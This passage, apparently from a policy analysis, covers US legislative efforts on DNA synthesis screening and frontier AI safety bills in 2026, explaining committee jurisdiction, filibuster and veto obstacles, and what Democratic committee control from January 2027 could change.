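*Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, lists no endorsements from AI companies, only from biotechnology companies, a research consortium and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The commission's earlier recommendations partly inspired the bill, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026).

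Lawmakers had been discussing the problem even longer. A letter published by Representative Julia Brownley's office (2024) called for regular tests in which outsiders try to order dangerous sequences. A House subcommittee examined AI and biosecurity in December 2025 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, 2025). Trump's AI Action Plan also backed screening, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

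The letter therefore did not produce the bill, and its signatories, who applauded "the legislative efforts currently underway", did not suggest that it had. Any effect on the text would probably appear in provisions on record-keeping, because the bill as introduced has no general requirement for sellers to keep records of orders. If a later version adds one, the letter may be part of the reason.

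On 24 June Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to the White House science office about sellers that might not screen customers or keep records of past orders. It cited the letter in its first footnote, a small early sign that lawmakers found the letter useful. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, may have planned to raise the issue anyway, but the executives gave his staff prominent support for it.

The executives could agree on screening partly because DNA sellers would do the work and it would cost the AI companies almost nothing. The sellers that signed the letter also had reasons to support a rule, since companies that screen voluntarily compete with others that save money by not screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) counted industry support among the reasons for the policy's momentum but also warned of regulatory capture, congressional gridlock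 and limits on agencies' jurisdiction.

The executive branch has since adopted a screening policy for federally funded science. Congress would still have to extend screening to everyone else, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative explained in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The Cotton–Klobuchar bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

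### Why contact has produced many bills and no frontier law

One member can introduce a bill, and a company can make that easier by explaining the technology or suggesting text. But the company cannot supply floor time or 60 Senate votes, so more contact with companies can lead to many more bills without more laws.

In summer 2026, House committees approved 11 AI bills that did not get a floor vote. After committee, the bills' next obstacle was the House leadership.

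Speaker Mike Johnson has mostly followed the White House. After his September lunch with Trump and the AI executives, he promised only that lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate", Roll Call reported. Johnson had little to gain from making Republicans vote on a safety bill that Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, might veto.

Republicans hold 53 Senate seats, so they need at least seven votes from outside their party to end a filibuster. A bill that overrides state AI laws risks losing Democrats. Leaving those laws alone risks losing Ted Cruz, whose committee would normally handle the bill and who said that federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". The coalition organised by ARI asked Congress instead for a "strong floor" that states could exceed.

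Mark Warner said he had pared down his safety board bill as far as possible before asking the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but a single objection, from Ted Cruz, blocked it. The bill still included safety plans, early government access to models and deadlines for reporting incidents, normally 30 days but 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security.

Jurisdiction makes agreement harder. Sponsors have given testing or emergency powers to the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce, and each choice can involve different committee chairs. The Armed Services committees write the defence bill, but negotiators waited for Scott's approval before adding the chip bill's export controls, which came from his committee. To attach a frontier safety law, sponsors would probably have needed Cruz's approval in the same way.

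The companies have also failed to unite behind one bill. Their leaders signed the same document on DNA screening, but Gold and Wu found OpenAI and Anthropic divided on the September talks about frontier AI. When the companies disagree, a member who would rather wait can cite one that objects.

The administration has made its own arrangements with the companies, including informal testing of models and the voluntary commitment signed in September, so congressional leaders can say the government is already dealing with the problem.

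Companies may like informal arrangements because they carry no statutory fines. But the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June showed that officials can change the terms abruptly. If an administration used its informal power against more companies, those companies might start to see a law with hearings and deadlines as protection.

### What Democrats can change in January 2027

The members in the table are in line to lead important committees because they are now the senior Democrats on them, but the party still has to confirm its choices.

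| Member | Panel | What the member could do |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Cantwell | Senate Commerce | Hold a markup on a regulator within the Commerce Department |
| Elizabeth Warren | Senate Banking | Investigate how officials enforce chip export controls |
| Richard Blumenthal | Senate investigations subcommittee | Subpoena a company without Republican consent |
| Frank Pallone | House Energy and Commerce | Advance oversight bills and use a data centre moratorium as pressure |
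| Bennie Thompson | House Homeland Security | Summon the chief executives who sent deputies in 2025 |

Blumenthal's position as chair of the investigations subcommittee could matter most to the companies. He could order OpenAI to hand over the details missing from its report on the Hugging Face attack, while Josh Hawley could only ask for them in his own investigation.

The threat of a subpoena may be enough to get an executive to answer questions. In November John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who leads the House select committee on China, said that he and two other chairs would subpoena Huang if he did not agree to a date. Huang gave them a long private interview on 1 December.

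Members in the minority have weaker oversight powers. In July Warren used a legal right to demand export-control information from the administration, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). If she were chair, she could also call officials and executives to public hearings and seek a subpoena with the senior Republican's consent or a committee vote.

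Democrats will also control the House floor. With at least 258 seats, they can pass a bill by simple majority even if 40 of their members vote against it, assuming everyone votes. Johnson could no longer keep an AI bill off the schedule after a committee approves it. Democrats would still disagree over preemption, taxes and a data centre moratorium, and their leaders would still have to choose which bills to bring up.

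Ted Lieu has proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. The House can create one by passing a resolution, without the Senate or the president. The House could give the committee subpoena power and let its members examine safety, jobs and national security together, instead of in separate committees. But select committees usually investigate and recommend, while the standing committees keep the power to approve legislation. Moolenaar's committee, for example, helped investigate Nvidia, but the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House chip bill. Standing committee chairs who have waited years for their posts are unlikely to give up jurisdiction over AI willingly.

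### What a majority cannot do alone

Senate Democrats will still need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Hawley and John Kennedy, who have both sponsored safety bills, are the most obvious people to ask, but even if both agreed, Democrats would need two more. Kennedy's bill is much narrower than anything Cantwell or Warner has proposed, and he might not support theirs.

Trump's veto is even harder to overcome. In his first term he vetoed ten bills, and Congress overrode only one veto, on the defence bill for fiscal 2021. Many Republicans who rarely opposed him were unwilling to let that bill fail.

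The next defence bill is therefore probably the Democrats' best chance of passing a binding safety law. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have "no choice but to bargain" over chip limits, partly because of the scandal. A testing requirement would be harder to pass, because Republicans could support the chip ban as Trump's own policy but would have to reject his claim that AI needs no guardrail except a strong president if they voted for mandatory testing.
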